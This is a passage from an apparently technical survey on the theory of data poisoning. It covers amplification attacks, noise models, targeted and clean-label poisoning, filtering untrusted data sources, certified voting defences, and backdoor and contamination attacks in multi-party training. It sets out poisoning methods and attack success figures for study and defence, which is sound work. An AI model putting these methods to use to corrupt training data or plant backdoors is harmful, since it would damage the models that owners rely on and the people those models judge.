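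Although p-tampering can make an error on a chosen input more likely, it doesn't generally stop a learner from learning. Suppose some rule the learner considers is exactly right, and with enough honest data any rule that fits the data is approximately right. About (1 − p)n of the n examples are still an honest random sample, and the tampered examples are correct too, so the exactly right rule still fits the whole set. Any other rule that fits the whole set also fits the honest sample, so it is approximately right if that sample is large enough. The learner can therefore make up for the tampering with a larger training set, for any p below 1.

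This argument fails if the adversary can look at the examples before deciding which to replace. Suppose there are 20 equally likely inputs and the adversary may replace 10% of the examples. It picks one input, which makes up about 5% of the data, and replaces every occurrence with a correctly labelled example of another input. The learner never sees that input, so it has to guess the label. If both labels are equally likely, the average error is 2.5%, however large the training set.

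### Choosing about √n examples

The freedom to choose which examples to replace also makes it much easier to cause a specific failure. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, study an adversary who sees all n training examples and then replaces some of them with other correctly labelled ones. If a bad outcome has probability μ in honest training, the adversary can raise it to at least 1 − γ by changing no more than

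√(n · ln(1/(μγ)))

examples. It can make the outcome certain by changing at most √(n·ln(1/μ)/2) examples on average.

With 10,000 examples, the adversary can raise the probability of failure from 1% to 99% by changing about 300 of them, or 3%. With a million examples, it needs to change about 3,000, or 0.3%. Full control of 3% of the parties, chosen in advance, guarantees an increase from 1% to only 1.15%.

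The reason is concentration of measure. Let D be the number of examples that the adversary must change to get the bad outcome. Changing one example changes D by at most 1. By McDiarmid's inequality, such a function of n independent examples falls a or more below its mean with probability at most e^(−2a²/n). D is zero when the bad outcome happens without any changes, which has probability μ. If the mean of D is a, then μ ≤ e^(−2a²/n), and so a ≤ √(n·ln(1/μ)/2).

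Coin tosses show both the strength and the weakness of this attack. In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the probability of at least 5,117 heads is about 1%. A typical sequence has about 5,000 heads, so an adversary can reach 5,117 by changing 117 tails to heads. This makes a rare result certain, but an owner who uses the tosses to estimate the probability of heads still gets 51.2% instead of 50%, an error no larger than chance could have produced.

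The theorem assumes a deterministic learner, or a bad outcome defined directly in terms of the training data. The adversary also needs the whole training set in advance and unlimited computing power. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, removed both of these requirements on the adversary by adapting another attack on coin tossing. Their adversary handles the examples as they arrive and estimates r, the current chance of a bad outcome, by simulation. It replaces an example if the best replacement would raise r by at least t, or if keeping the example would lower r by at least t, where t is of order 1/√n.

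Each example the adversary keeps changes r by less than t, and these changes largely cancel out. Each replacement raises r by at least t, compared with either its previous value or the value it would have had with the original example. So about 1/t replacements are enough, which is on the order of √n. The method needs a μ that doesn't shrink as the training set grows. If μ is smaller than about 1/√n, the adversary has to make t so small that the limit on replacements exceeds n.

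Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019) solved this in *Computational Concentration of Measure* by measuring changes in r as ratios. If r is 0.001, one unlucky example can reduce it to zero without triggering a rule that requires a change of at least 0.01. Their adversary replaces an example if the replacement would multiply r by at least eᵗ, or if keeping the example would multiply r by e⁻ᵗ or less. In the ideal version, where the adversary knows r exactly, it never lets r reach zero, so the bad outcome always occurs.

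Over the whole attack, ln r has to rise from ln μ to 0, a total of ln(1/μ). Each replacement contributes at least t, while random movement loses at most t²/2 per example on average. Hence

t · (expected number of replacements) − nt²/2 ≤ ln(1/μ).

The best choice of t gives at most √(2n·ln(1/μ)) expected replacements. For 10,000 examples and a 1% chance of failure, this bound is again about 300, twice the average for an adversary who sees all the data first.

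Simulation can't estimate r reliably when r is tiny, so the practical version of the attack stops if r falls too low. This version succeeds with probability 1 − δ, changes on the order of √(n·ln(1/(μδ))) examples and takes time polynomial in n, 1/μ and 1/δ.

### Corrupting parties during training

In the multi-party theorem, the adversary picks its k parties at the start. Mahloujifar and colleagues left open what it could do if it chose them as the protocol runs. Etesami and colleagues answer this for protocols in which each of m parties sends one message. Their adversary reads each message before deciding whether to corrupt the sender and replace the message. If μ is at least one over some polynomial in m, corrupting on the order of √m parties, up to logarithmic factors, makes the bad outcome almost certain.

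The earlier example in which every party must send a bad message shows how much this helps. Suppose there are 1,000 parties and each sends a bad message with probability 99.54%, so all of them do so 1% of the time. An adversary who corrupts ten parties in advance raises this to 1.05%. An adversary who reads the messages first can limit its corruptions to parties about to send a good one. There are fewer than five of these on average, so ten corruptions are enough about 99% of the time.

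In practice, this adversary would have to be able to break into any party just after that party had prepared its message. The result is also weak for small groups, because √m is a small share of m only when m is large. For a failure with a 1% probability, the bound on the expected number of corrupted parties is about 30 out of 100. For the eight hospitals, the bound is more than eight, so it guarantees nothing. In federated learning, each party sends many updates, and the theorem then limits the number of altered updates rather than corrupted parties.

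### Outcomes too rare to amplify

All these attacks raise the probability of an outcome that honest training sometimes produces, so they are of little use for steering a learner to one exact set of weights. If honest training produces those weights with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the theorem guarantees an adversary with half the parties a probability of only 10⁻⁵⁰. The model-targeted attacks described earlier can do far better because they use points that honest data wouldn't contain.

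The theorems are also compatible with learners that provably resist poisoning, because the probability that such learners fail on honest data is extremely small. By the formula for √n changes, if a deterministic learner has more than a 50% chance of withstanding the best possible replacement of a share λ of its n examples, its failure probability on honest data must be below 2e^(−λ²n). For 10,000 examples and λ = 5%, this bound is about one failure in 36 billion honest training runs.

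## The error that a corrupted fraction forces on every learner

The theorem on corrupted parties shows that an adversary can raise the probability of failures that honest training already produces occasionally. Theorists have also worked out the lowest error rate any learner can achieve when an adversary controls part of the data.

Their usual setting is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in which a learner draws labelled examples from an unknown distribution and knows only that the correct rule belongs to a given class. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must return a model whose error on new examples from the same distribution is below ε, whatever the distribution and the rule. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, explains that the definition allows some error (ε) because a rare case may never come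 up in training, and some chance of failure (δ) because the sample may be unrepresentative.

Valiant proposed this model in 1984 and added malicious noise a year later. Malicious noise is p-tampering without the requirement that labels be correct. The adversary controls each example with probability η and chooses each replacement knowing everything that has happened so far.

### Two worlds with the same data

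Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved that no PAC learner can tolerate malicious noise at a rate of ε/(1 + ε) or more. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives a short version of the proof. It requires two rules, c₁ and c₂, that agree on one input, u, and disagree on another, v. Any class with at least three rules contains such a pair. Suppose that both rules label u positive, but only c₁ labels v positive.

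1. Let v come up with probability ε and u with probability 1 − ε. A model that mislabels v then has an error of at least ε, which is too high.
2. Whenever the adversary gets control of an example, it sends v with the wrong label.
3. The learner therefore receives v with the right label with probability (1 − η)ε, and with the wrong label with probability η. The two are equal if η = ε/(1 + ε).
4. At that rate, the learner's data have the same distribution whether c₁ or c₂ is correct. A learner that usually labels v correctly in one world must usually mislabel it in the other.

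For ε = 10%, the required rate is 0.1/1.1 = 1/11, or about 9.1%. The learner then receives the following mixture.

| Example | Share if c₁ is correct | Share if c₂ is correct |
|---|---|---|
| u, positive | 9/11 | 9/11 |
| v, positive | 1/11 (honest) | 1/11 (tampered) |
| v, negative | 1/11 (tampered) | 1/11 (honest) |

At 9.1% tampering, no learner can guarantee an error below 10%. More data only helps the learner confirm that v carries each label half the time, and more computing power doesn't help. The same limit holds at higher tampering rates, because the adversary can use the excess to send honest examples.

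In the notation for poisoned datasets, η is the share λ, and the error the adversary can force, η/(1 − η), equals the poisoning ratio ε_d. The adversary needs one bad example for every honest example of v.

The proof assumes that the model gives each input a fixed label. A model that labels v by a fresh coin toss each time has an error of only 5% in either world. For models with fixed labels, a learner can get arbitrarily close to an error of η/(1 − η) by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples. The correct rule disagrees only with tampered examples, which make up at most η of the sample, so the chosen rule also disagrees with at most η of the sample. If the chosen rule has a true error of e, the honest examples it gets wrong make up about e(1 − η) of the sample. Hence e(1 − η) ≤ η, so e ≤ η/(1 − η), apart from sampling error, which shrinks as the data grow.

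Noise that affects only the labels is much less harmful. If each label flips with probability η, a rule with true error R disagrees with a fraction η + R(1 − 2η) of the noisy labels. At η = 40%, the correct rule disagrees with 40% of them and a rule with 10% error disagrees with 42%, so a large enough sample can distinguish the two. Diochnos shows that learners can tolerate any rate below 50%, even if an adversary decides which of the permitted flips to make. That adversary would have to wait for v to be drawn and could mislabel it less than half the time.

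### When the adversary picks the examples to replace

In 2002, Nader Bshouty, Nadav Eiron and Eyal Kushilevitz gave the adversary more freedom. In their nasty noise model, the adversary sees the whole sample of n examples before choosing which to replace. The number it may replace is random, with an average of ηn.

The lowest error a learner can guarantee with fixed labels is now 2η. To force this error, the adversary uses the same two rules but gives v probability 2η and flips its label half the time it appears, so both labels of v are again equally common. At η = 1/11, the lowest guaranteed error is 18.2%, compared with 10% under malicious noise.

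A learner can also get close to 2η by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples. A rule with true error e is wrong on about en of the original examples, and the adversary can remove at most about ηn of those, so the rule still disagrees with at least about (e − η)n examples. The correct rule disagrees with at most ηn, which is fewer whenever e is above 2η.

Both arguments let the learner search through every rule in the class, which often takes far too long. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied learners that run in polynomial time and found that the answer depends on whether the learner must succeed on every distribution. If it must, nasty noise is essentially no harder. They convert any polynomial-time learner with error ε under malicious noise into a polynomial-time learner with error of about ε(1 − η) + η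 under nasty noise at the same rate. When ε has its best possible value, η/(1 − η), the new error is about 2η, so the conversion adds no error beyond the unavoidable difference between the two kinds of noise.

If the distribution is fixed and known, the gap between malicious and nasty noise can be arbitrarily large. Blanc and colleagues show this assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, which much of cryptography relies on). For any fraction chosen in advance, such as a thousandth, they construct a class of functions to be learned. Fast learners reach high accuracy on this class under malicious noise at some rate η, but no fast learner reaches even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at that fraction of η.

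These classes are artificial, and a natural kind of learner avoids the problem. If adding the same input once with each label never changes a learner's output, the learner can tolerate nasty noise at nearly half the rate at which it tolerates malicious noise. This is because a malicious adversary can imitate a replacement by adding two examples, one to cancel the honest example and one to take its place.

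### Attacks on one known test point

So far the adversary has had to raise the overall error. In this setting, it sees both the sample and the test point before changing up to ηn examples, so it can target that point. The error is now the probability that the adversary can force a mistake on a random test point.

In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) proved that if some rule in the class is perfect, the best achievable error is of order dη, where d is the VC dimension of the class and η is the corrupted fraction of the training set.

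To see why d matters, take a class with d = 101 and choose 101 inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. Give 100 of them a probability of 0.05% each and the last one the remaining 95%, and choose the labels at random. In a million examples, each rare input appears about 500 times. An adversary with η = 0.1% can change 1,000 examples, so it can rewrite every label of whichever rare input is the test point. Because the labels are random, the learner can't infer the missing label from the other inputs, and the adversary can force a mistake at least half the time. Since 5% of test points are rare inputs, the error is at least about 2.5%. Without knowing the test point, the same adversary could force an error of only 2η = 0.2%, because it would have to spread its changes across the inputs.

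The learner that achieves the optimal rate splits the data into about 7ηn blocks, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. In the example, this means 7,000 blocks of about 143 examples. The proof has three parts:

- Changing ηn examples can affect at most about a seventh of the blocks, or a sixth after allowing for rounding.
- A good learner trained on 1/(7η) clean examples has an average error of at most 7ηd. By Markov's inequality, the probability that at least a sixth of the clean models would mislabel the test point is at most six times that, or 42ηd.
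- Otherwise, fewer than a sixth of the models were wrong to begin with and the adversary can change at most another sixth. Fewer than a third are then wrong, and the vote is correct.

Larger blocks would make each model more accurate but leave fewer models, so each changed example would affect a larger share of the vote. The vote count also certifies how stable each prediction is, though not whether it is correct. If 5,000 models vote for one label and 2,000 for the other, no change to 1,499 examples can reverse the result.

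Hanneke and colleagues prove that the optimal error on the worst distribution is at most 42dη and at least dη/32 (or 1%, if that is smaller). For d = 10 and η = 0.1%, this error could be anywhere between 0.03% and 42%.

### When no model is perfect

In most real problems, even the best model in the class makes some mistakes, so theorists measure a learner by its excess error, which is its error minus the best model's. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, proved that the optimal excess error is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. Halving the corruption therefore reduces the excess error by only about 30%. The constants are again loose. The lower bound is √(dη)/36, and the upper bound is 36√(dη)·ln(e/(dη)), which is below 100% only if dη is less than about four in a million.

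A learner needs randomness to achieve this rate, as a simple problem shows. The learner sees n tosses of a coin and has to predict one more. The adversary knows the outcome of the extra toss and may change a fraction η of the others.

Suppose the coin is fair, there are 10,000 tosses and the adversary may change 200 of them. A learner that predicts the majority outcome is wrong nearly every time, because the number of heads is almost always within 200 of 5,000 and the adversary can make either outcome the majority. The best possible error for a fair coin is 50%. Every other deterministic learner has the same weakness for some coin. Its probability of predicting heads rises from 0 for a coin that always lands tails to 1 for a coin that always lands heads, so for some coin in between it is one half. For that coin, by concentration of measure, changing on the order of √n of the n tosses is enough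 to get either prediction from almost any sample.

In Hanneke and colleagues' version of this result, the error is at least twice the best model's. Their deterministic voting learner can still do well if the best model is nearly perfect, because its error is at most a constant times the best model's error, plus a term of order dη.

Now suppose the learner picks 51 of the 10,000 tosses at random and predicts their majority outcome. If the adversary turns 200 tails into heads, the share of heads rises from 50% to 52%, and the probability that most of the 51 are heads rises from 50% to about 61%. The learner's error is therefore about 61% instead of nearly 100%.

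No learner can reduce excess error below order √η. Take η = 1%, and let F(p) be the probability that the learner predicts heads after seeing honest tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. At p = 70%, predicting tails instead of heads adds 40 percentage points to the error. If the learner's excess error on honest data is at most 10 points, F(70%) must therefore be at least 75% and, by symmetry, F(30%) must be at most 25%. F rises by at least 50 points between p = 30% and p = 70%, so it must rise by at least 2.5 points over some two-point interval of p.

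The adversary chooses the coin in the middle of that interval. If the test toss is heads, the adversary changes 1% of the sample from heads to tails, and if the toss is tails, the adversary does the reverse. The learner's error then rises by at least about 0.75 points. For general η, F must rise by a constant amount over a range of order √η. That range contains about 1/√η intervals of width η, so F rises by at least order √η in one of them.

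For a class of VC dimension d, the adversary uses d coins. The learner has to predict a toss of one of them, and the adversary uses all its corruptions on that coin's tosses. Those tosses make up only 1/d of the sample, so the adversary can corrupt a fraction dη of them, which gives an error of √(dη). In the proof, the coins' biases are independent and random, since otherwise the learner might infer one coin's bias from the others.

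To achieve the rate for a class of m models, Chornomaz and colleagues choose a model at random, giving model h a probability proportional to

exp(−t·L(h)), with t = √(ln m / η),

where L(h) is the share of training examples that h gets wrong. Changing a share η of the examples moves each L(h) by at most η, so it multiplies any model's probability by at most e^(2tη) = e^(2√(η·ln m)). The chosen model's average training error is within (ln m)/t = √(η·ln m) of the best. A larger t would favour accurate models more strongly but make the choice easier to manipulate. For infinite classes, the learner first uses a small random subsample to pick a finite set of representative models.

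The adversary gains nothing from seeing the learner's random numbers. The learner can draw one number r between 0 and 1 and predict heads if r is below its computed probability of heads. In the fair-coin example, the adversary can raise that probability from 50% to 61%. If the test toss is tails, the adversary succeeds whenever r is below 0.61, so its best move is to raise the probability whether or not it knows r.

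### Correct labels only

The adversary in these theorems may use false labels. *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) studies an adversary that knows the test point and can add as many examples as it likes, provided they are correctly labelled. If some rule in the class makes no errors, this adversary can barely raise the overall error, for the same reason that p-tampering doesn't prevent learning.

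Individual test points may still be easy to attack. Suppose the learner must find which interval between 0 and 1 is labeled positive, and it returns the longest interval that contains no negative example. The correct interval is empty, so every number is negative. The adversary adds negative examples everywhere except in a small gap around the test point. That gap becomes the longest, and the learner labels the test point positive. The adversary can do this to any number not already in the sample, although the final model is wrong only on that gap. A learner that returns the shortest interval that fits the data doesn't have this weakness.

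For linear classifiers in two or more dimensions, no learner solves the problem. In the three-dimensional version of the proof, the honest data are all positive and lie on a circle where a flat boundary cuts a sphere. The adversary adds negative points on a mirror-image circle that touches the first only at the test point. These labels are correct, because the second circle lies on the negative side of the boundary everywhere else. But the data would look the same if the second circle were honest and the first were the adversary's, in which case the test point would be negative. The learner is therefore wrong half the time.

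If the data stay a fixed distance from the boundary, learning becomes possible again, but the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the dimension. Blum and colleagues prove that this exponential growth can occur for the support vector machine even if the adversary adds only one point.

If an attacker adds at most t points, about dt/ε honest examples are enough to keep the share of vulnerable test points below ε, and some classes need that many, up to logarithmic factors. With n honest examples, the vulnerable share is therefore of order d·t/n, or d times the poisoning ratio. The rate is the same when the attacker can use false labels, so in the worst case, checking that every label is correct gives the owner little extra protection against a limited number of added points.

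### Label changes in real datasets

All these lower bounds let the adversary, or whoever constructs the proof, choose the distribution. Diochnos calls this a weakness of the PAC model, because one artificial distribution is enough to rule out a guarantee. Kearns and Li's theorem uses only two inputs, so it doesn't imply that 9.1% tampering would cause a 10% error on a given set of emails. The min-max certificate described earlier applies to a particular dataset, but it bounds overall loss rather than the risk to one prediction.

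Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, measured that risk on 15 datasets. For each test point, they looked for the smallest number of training labels to flip so that some linear classifier fits all the resulting labels and gives the test point the wrong label the attacker wants. Finding the exact number is NP-complete, so they computed two bounds:

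- For the upper bound, they added many copies of the test point with the wanted label, trained a classifier and counted the original examples it got wrong. Flipping those labels is enough.
- For the lower bound, they split the data into small parts, solved each part exactly and added up the answers. The flips that work for the whole dataset must also work within each part, so the sum can't be too high.

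In a set of 1,404 handwritten 0s and 4s, flipping two labels was enough to get one particular 0 classified as a 4. The theorems give no useful guarantee here, because with 16 features per digit (d = 17) and two changed examples, the voting learner's error bound of 42dη already exceeds 100%.

Over whole datasets, the average upper bound ranged from about 1% of the training labels for the digits to more than 30% for loan applications. For census records it was about 3%. In 11 of the 15 datasets, the average lower bound was less than one label, so most of the upper bounds could be much too high.

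A large upper bound on the number of label flips an attack needs is poor evidence of safety. The bound requires the classifier to fit every label after the flips, so it includes honest examples that the classifier would have got wrong anyway. On a set of 18,000 tweets, the average upper bound was 4,256 flips. An earlier method that uses the owner's model and loss function proposed only 216 flips on average for the test points where it found an answer. Retraining after those flips gave the attacker's intended label about 54% of the time.

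The small numbers can make attacks look easier than they are, because a suitable classifier only has to exist, and training may not find it. When Gupta and colleagues flipped the labels and retrained, the digit classifier gave the wanted label only 17% of the time, and the census classifier 33%. On the five datasets with the lowest average upper bounds, the success rate never exceeded 55%.

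## Learning when the source of each example is known

The lower bounds under malicious noise apply to a learner that sees a single pool of examples. In the earlier case with 9.1% tampering, the input v appeared equally often with each label, so more data couldn't show which label was right. Suppose the same data come from 11 parties, ten honest and one corrupted, and the learner knows which party sent each example. About a tenth of each honest party's examples are v with the correct label, while the corrupted party sends only v with the wrong label. A learner that counts parties instead of examples finds ten for the correct label and one against, so it labels v correctly.

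This works only if each honest party sends enough examples that they are likely to include v. An honest party that sends 50 examples misses v about 0.5% of the time. If each party sends only one example, knowing the source doesn't help.

### Batches from untrusted parties

*Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Qiao and Valiant, 2017) shows how much larger batches reduce the error. Its motivating example is a phone keyboard that learns which words people type next. Each user supplies too little data to learn from alone, and some users may be malicious. Suppose m parties each send b examples, and k of them, a share α = k/m, are corrupted and can choose their batches after seeing the honest ones. If all honest parties draw from the same distribution, the best achievable error is of order α/√b.

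Suppose a learner must estimate a coin's probability of heads when 10% of the parties are corrupted. If it pools all the tosses, a coin that lands heads 44.4% of the time, with added heads, looks exactly like a 55.6% coin with added tails, so an error of 5.6 percentage points is unavoidable however many tosses there are. If it keeps each party's tosses in a separate batch of 50, Qiao and Valiant's lower bound rules out only errors below half a percentage point. That bound falls to 0.05 points with 5,000 tosses per batch, but adding more parties doesn't lower it in either case.

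The square root comes from the spread of honest results. In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads has a standard deviation of half a percentage point, so a party that reports 60% heads is obviously lying. To avoid standing out, corrupted parties must stay within this spread, which shrinks like 1/√b. Since they make up a share α of the parties, they can shift the overall estimate by about α/√b.

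Even the median of the parties' results achieves this rate for a fair coin. If a tenth of the parties report impossibly high shares, the median moves to about the 56th percentile of the honest results. With 10,000 tosses per party, that is only 0.07 percentage points above 50%.

For a distribution over n outcomes, Qiao and Valiant's learner estimates the probability of each of the 2ⁿ sets of outcomes, then looks for a distribution that agrees with all the estimates. This takes time exponential in n. *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Chen, Li and Moitra, 2019) gives polynomial-time algorithms whose error approaches the optimum.

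The proven guarantee is weak for small batches. It holds only for α below 1/900, and the proof bounds the error at 120α/√b. Pooling all the examples and using the observed frequencies gives an error of at most α, apart from sampling error. The proof therefore guarantees an improvement over pooling only when each party sends more than 14,400 examples.

Honest parties may also differ from one another. If each honest party's distribution can be up to ω away from the one the learner wants, the best achievable error becomes of order ω + α/√b. The ω term remains even with larger batches and no corruption, because all the honest parties might deviate in the same direction.

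### Filtering whole datasets

Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, proved a similar result for learning a model. The learner's error approaches that of the best model in the class as each party's dataset grows, provided that fewer than half of the parties are corrupted, all honest data come from one distribution, and error rates on a large enough sample are close to the true ones for every model in the class at once. No learner can guarantee this when the data form a single pool with malicious noise.

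Their learner filters the parties before training:

1. For each pair of parties, it finds the model in the class whose average losses on the two datasets differ most. This largest difference is the discrepancy between the datasets.
2. It trusts a party whose discrepancy from at least half of the others is below a threshold, which shrinks as the datasets grow.
3. It trains one model on all the data from trusted parties.

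With high probability, honest datasets are all close to one another, so they all pass. Because the corrupted parties are a minority, a corrupted dataset can pass only if it is close to at least one honest dataset. Every model's loss on it is then close to the loss on honest data, so including it does little harm.

For many common classes, the excess error is of order

1/√((m − k)b) + α/√b,

up to logarithmic factors. The first term is the error from learning on all the honest data together, and the second is the extra error due to the corrupted parties. With 11 parties, one of them corrupted, and 10,000 examples each, the terms are 0.32% and 0.09%, leaving out constants. A party that learned only from its own data would have an error of order 1%. Honest parties therefore gain from sharing even though one of the others is malicious. The learner doesn't need to know α, and if nobody is corrupted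 it loses nothing in the rate.

The formula assumes that the adversary's parties are fixed in advance. If the adversary inspects all the data before choosing which parties to corrupt, the proof gives α^(1/4) instead of α in the second term. Konstantinov and colleagues suspect that a better proof would improve this.

A learner that merges the datasets before training loses the guarantee. The adversary is just as restricted as before, but the learner can no longer use the source of each example to detect it. For any such learner, some distribution and some adversary make the error exceed α/(8(1 − α)) with probability above 5%, regardless of how much data each party sends. If one party in 11 is corrupted, this error threshold is 1.25%.

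Adding more parties can't make up for each party having a small dataset. Suppose each party sends b = 100 examples, a fraction α = 10% of the parties are corrupted, and some input has a probability of 0.1%. Only about 9% of all parties are honest and have this input in their data. Each corrupted party includes it once with the wrong label, so the wrong label is at least as common as the correct one. No single dataset looks suspicious, and adding parties leaves the proportions unchanged. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that an error of order α/b is unavoidable for this reason.

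The filter has two practical weaknesses. To find the discrepancy, it must search over every model in the class, and the theorem does not account for the time this takes. The filter also relies on honest datasets being similar. If one hospital treats much older patients than the others, its discrepancy from them may stay large however many scans it sends. A threshold loose enough to keep that hospital's data would also admit more harmful data. Konstantinov and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Mingda Qiao for parties that share a labelling rule but have different kinds of input. Qiao showed that a learner can find a good model for each party despite corruption, but not a single good model for all of them.

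### One vote per party

A simpler method is to use the voting learner from the last section but train one model per party instead of one per block. A corrupted party can then change only one vote, whatever it does to its data.

Suppose that 11 parties' models classify a scan, and the vote is 8 to 3 for "healthy". One corrupted party could change this to 7 to 4, and two could change it to 6 to 5. Three could make it 5 to 6 and reverse the result. The prediction is therefore certain to withstand two corrupted parties. In general, with a gap of g votes between the top two labels, it withstands

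⌈g/2⌉ − 1

corrupted parties, and here ⌈5/2⌉ − 1 = 2.

The same calculation works if the poisoning has already happened. If the owner sees a vote of 8 to 3 and at most two parties are corrupted, honest data from those two would have led to the same prediction. Unlike the filter's guarantee, this certificate doesn't assume that honest parties have similar data. Differences in their data can still make the models disagree, which shrinks the gap in votes and weakens the certificate.

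Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, apply the idea to a single dataset with no record of sources. They split the data into partitions using a hash function, a fixed rule that turns each example into a number, and train a neural network on each partition. For images, they add up the pixel values and divide by the number of partitions, and the remainder determines which partition the image goes in. The rule must depend only on the example, since otherwise one added image might reshuffle all the partitions. Training must also be exactly repeatable, so they sort the examples and fix the random seeds.

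Adding or removing an image can change one vote, but altering an image can change two because the altered version may be assigned to a different partition. The table shows how many additions and removals can be made with provably no change to the predictions for at least half of the test images. The traffic sign dataset is German and has 43 classes.

| Data | Partitions | Accuracy without poison | Additions and removals withstood |
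|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

With 3,000 partitions, each MNIST model trains on about 20 images, which is still enough for a useful vote. On CIFAR-10, increasing the partitions from 50 to 250 lowers both the accuracy and the certificate. The nine certified images are about 0.02% of that training set, whereas the main *Witches' Brew* attack altered 500. The models may withstand more than the certificate guarantees, but the guarantee is far too small to cover such attacks.

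If the attacker can change only labels, every model can safely learn features from all the images and use only the labels in its own partition. On CIFAR-10, this method reached 89.0% accuracy with 1,000 partitions, and its predictions for half of the test images withstood 392 label changes. For the MNIST digits 1 and 7, a specialised version had 95.5% accuracy, and each of its correct predictions withstood 5,952 changes among 13,007 labels.

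*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the method's certificates by using each example to train several models. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the votes also protect against backdoors, as long as the trigger alone doesn't fool an unpoisoned model.

### The lethal dose conjecture

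In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that if the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to classify a given input accurately, then no defence can withstand more than about N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N.

The rule is easy to check when labels follow no pattern. Suppose there are 100 equally likely inputs with unrelated labels. A learner has to see an input to know its label, so it needs on the order of 100 examples. In a training set of 100,000, each input appears about 1,000 times, so an adversary can hide that input's label by changing about 1,000 examples, which is N/n. Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for this case and for one in which each class has a single input.

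They also give a more general argument. Suppose two data distributions call for different predictions and have total variation distance Δ. A learner needs at least on the order of 1/Δ clean examples to tell them apart, and an adversary can make one look like the other by changing about ΔN of the N examples. These quantities fit the conjecture if on the order of 1/Δ clean examples are also enough to learn.

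With noisy labels, the number of changes given by the conjecture is often too small to defeat the learner. Suppose the learner must predict the more likely side of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The majority of 2,500 tosses is right about 84% of the time. By the conjecture, about 400 changes should then defeat any learner with a million tosses. But a million clean tosses include about 510,000 heads, so the adversary must change about 10,000 of them to give tails a majority. If the coin lands heads 50.1% of the time, about 4 changes should be enough by the conjecture, but the adversary needs about 1,000. The ratio between the two numbers keeps growing as the coin gets fairer, so the conjecture can't hold in this form for noisy labels. Wang and colleagues' proof for Gaussian classes has the same gap, because it shows only that the learner needs at least a certain number of clean examples.

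If the conjecture were true, partitioned voting with the most efficient learner would be within a constant factor of the best possible defence. For the 51% coin, it falls far short. Splitting a million tosses into 400 blocks of 2,500 gives a vote of about 336 to 64, which certifies the result against only about 135 changes. A plain majority over all the tosses withstands nearly 10,000.

The practical advice still seems sound, because a learner that needs less data allows more partitions at the same accuracy. With stronger data augmentation, Wang and colleagues' models reached similar accuracy using half the data on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third of the data on the traffic signs. The certificates roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on the traffic signs.

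The conjecture also concerns one test input at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* argues that the conjecture overstates the danger of attacks on overall accuracy, since one set of poisoned examples may not work for every input.

### When nobody can inspect the data

Hospitals or banks that can't show each other their records can still train a model together through secure multi-party computation. Each party splits its data into random-looking pieces and sends them to different servers. To share the number 42, for example, a party could send a random number r to one server and 42 − r to another. The servers then jointly train the model on the pieces, and no single server learns the data.

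The protocol guarantees that the servers carry out the agreed training correctly, but not that the inputs are honest. It also makes the usual checks much harder, because nobody can inspect the data for strange examples or wrong labels. In the tests in *SafeNet* (Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea, 2022), one poisoned data owner out of 20 was enough to plant a backdoor that worked 100% of the time. Attacks on particular inputs succeeded more than 83% of the time. Neither attack showed up in ordinary accuracy figures.

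A party can help the others and harm them at the same time. *Contamination Attacks and Mitigation in Multi-Party Machine Learning* (Hayes and Ohrimenko, 2019) describes banks that pool their records to predict which mortgage applications to reject. One bank alters some of its records to link a sensitive attribute, such as gender or race, to rejection. The other banks then reject more applicants with that attribute, who may become customers of the malicious bank.

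In their experiments, the server gave a party the joint model only if that model had a lower validation error than one trained on the party's data alone. The attacker, one of ten parties, contaminated 5% of the combined records, about half of its own, by inserting a chosen attribute or word and changing the label. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's label to validation records with that attribute or word.

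| Data | False link | No contamination | 5% contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | A race attribute and low education | 0% | 22% |
| Credit cards | Single men and default | 11% | 23% |
| Newsgroup posts | The word "Computer" and baseball | 0% | 37% |

The joint model was still more accurate than the local ones, so the server would have released it to every party. Hayes and Ohrimenko's defence trains the model not to rely on trends specific to one party's data. They report that this mitigates the attack even when nobody knows which party, attribute or label is involved. The defence might also discard real differences between honest parties.

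SafeNet limits such attacks by giving each owner one vote. Each owner trains a model on its own data and secretly shares the model with the servers, along with a tenth of its data for validation. The servers drop models with poor accuracy on the combined validation data, and the remaining models vote on each query. A contaminated or backdoored model can easily pass the accuracy test, so the main protection comes from the vote. The certificate also covers owners who submit arbitrary models without training them.

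Suppose that t of the m owners are corrupted and each honest model is wrong with probability p. About (1 − p)(m − t) honest models then vote correctly, and they form a majority if

t < m(1 − 2p) / (2(1 − p)).

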